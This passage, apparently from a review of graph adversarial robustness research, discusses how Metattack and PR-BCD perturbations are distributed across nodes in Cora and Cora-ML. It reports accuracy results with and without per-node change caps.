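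On Cora and Citeseer, Mafi and colleagues compared the resulting attack with Nettack and another gradient-based attack. The resulting attack did more damage in all 20 comparisons and ran up to about 70 times faster than Nettack. On graphs with continuous features, replacing either factor with a random one made it four to five times weaker.

The formula gives larger changes to high-degree nodes, while Metattack targets low-degree nodes slightly more often. These findings are consistent because a high-degree node spreads a change in its features to many neighbours, but one more link has less effect on it. The formula also leaves out training, through which Metattack does most of its damage. It gives a closed-form answer for a simpler attack, but it does not identify harmful links.

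### How many changes fall on one node

Gosch and colleagues, in their work on adversarial training, object that Metattack's budget does not limit how many flips one node receives. They add that most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so three flips can outnumber a paper's original links. They report 798 changes for a 5% budget, but their own formula halves the sum of the degrees and would give 399 for the whole graph.

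In PR-BCD evasion attacks on Cora-ML at budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the successfully attacked nodes had more changed links than they had original links, so their correct class may no longer be clear. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) ask whether such changes preserve a node's meaning. Using artificial graphs from generative models, they found that changing more links than a node originally had usually alters its meaning.

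Gosch and colleagues then limited the changes at each node to half its number of links, rounded down, so no changes were allowed at a node with a single link. At a 10% budget, the capped attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.5% to 59.2%, and the uncapped attack lowered it to 57.4%. At a 25% budget, accuracy fell to 48.5% with the cap and 38.0% without it. Rewiring whole neighbourhoods therefore adds little to an evasion attack at moderate budgets, but it matters at large ones.

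Metattack instead concentrates its changes on the training nodes. Li and colleagues' counts for Cora at a 5% budget work out at about 1.1 changed links per training node and 0.1 for every other node. The average node in Cora has 4.1 links, so a typical training node keeps most of its neighbours. At a 20% budget, the average rises to 4.3 changes per training node, which is more than the number of links it started with. Results at that budget are therefore better evidence of what happens when training nodes have mostly the wrong neighbours than of the effect of small, hidden changes.

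A few training nodes could have dozens of new links without these averages showing it. A tester should therefore report the largest number of changes at any node and the share of training nodes with more changes than original links. A cap on changes per node would be easy to add to Metattack, because line 7 of Algorithm 1 already skips forbidden pairs. Running the attack with and without the cap would show how much of the poisoning damage depends on rewiring a few neighbourhoods.
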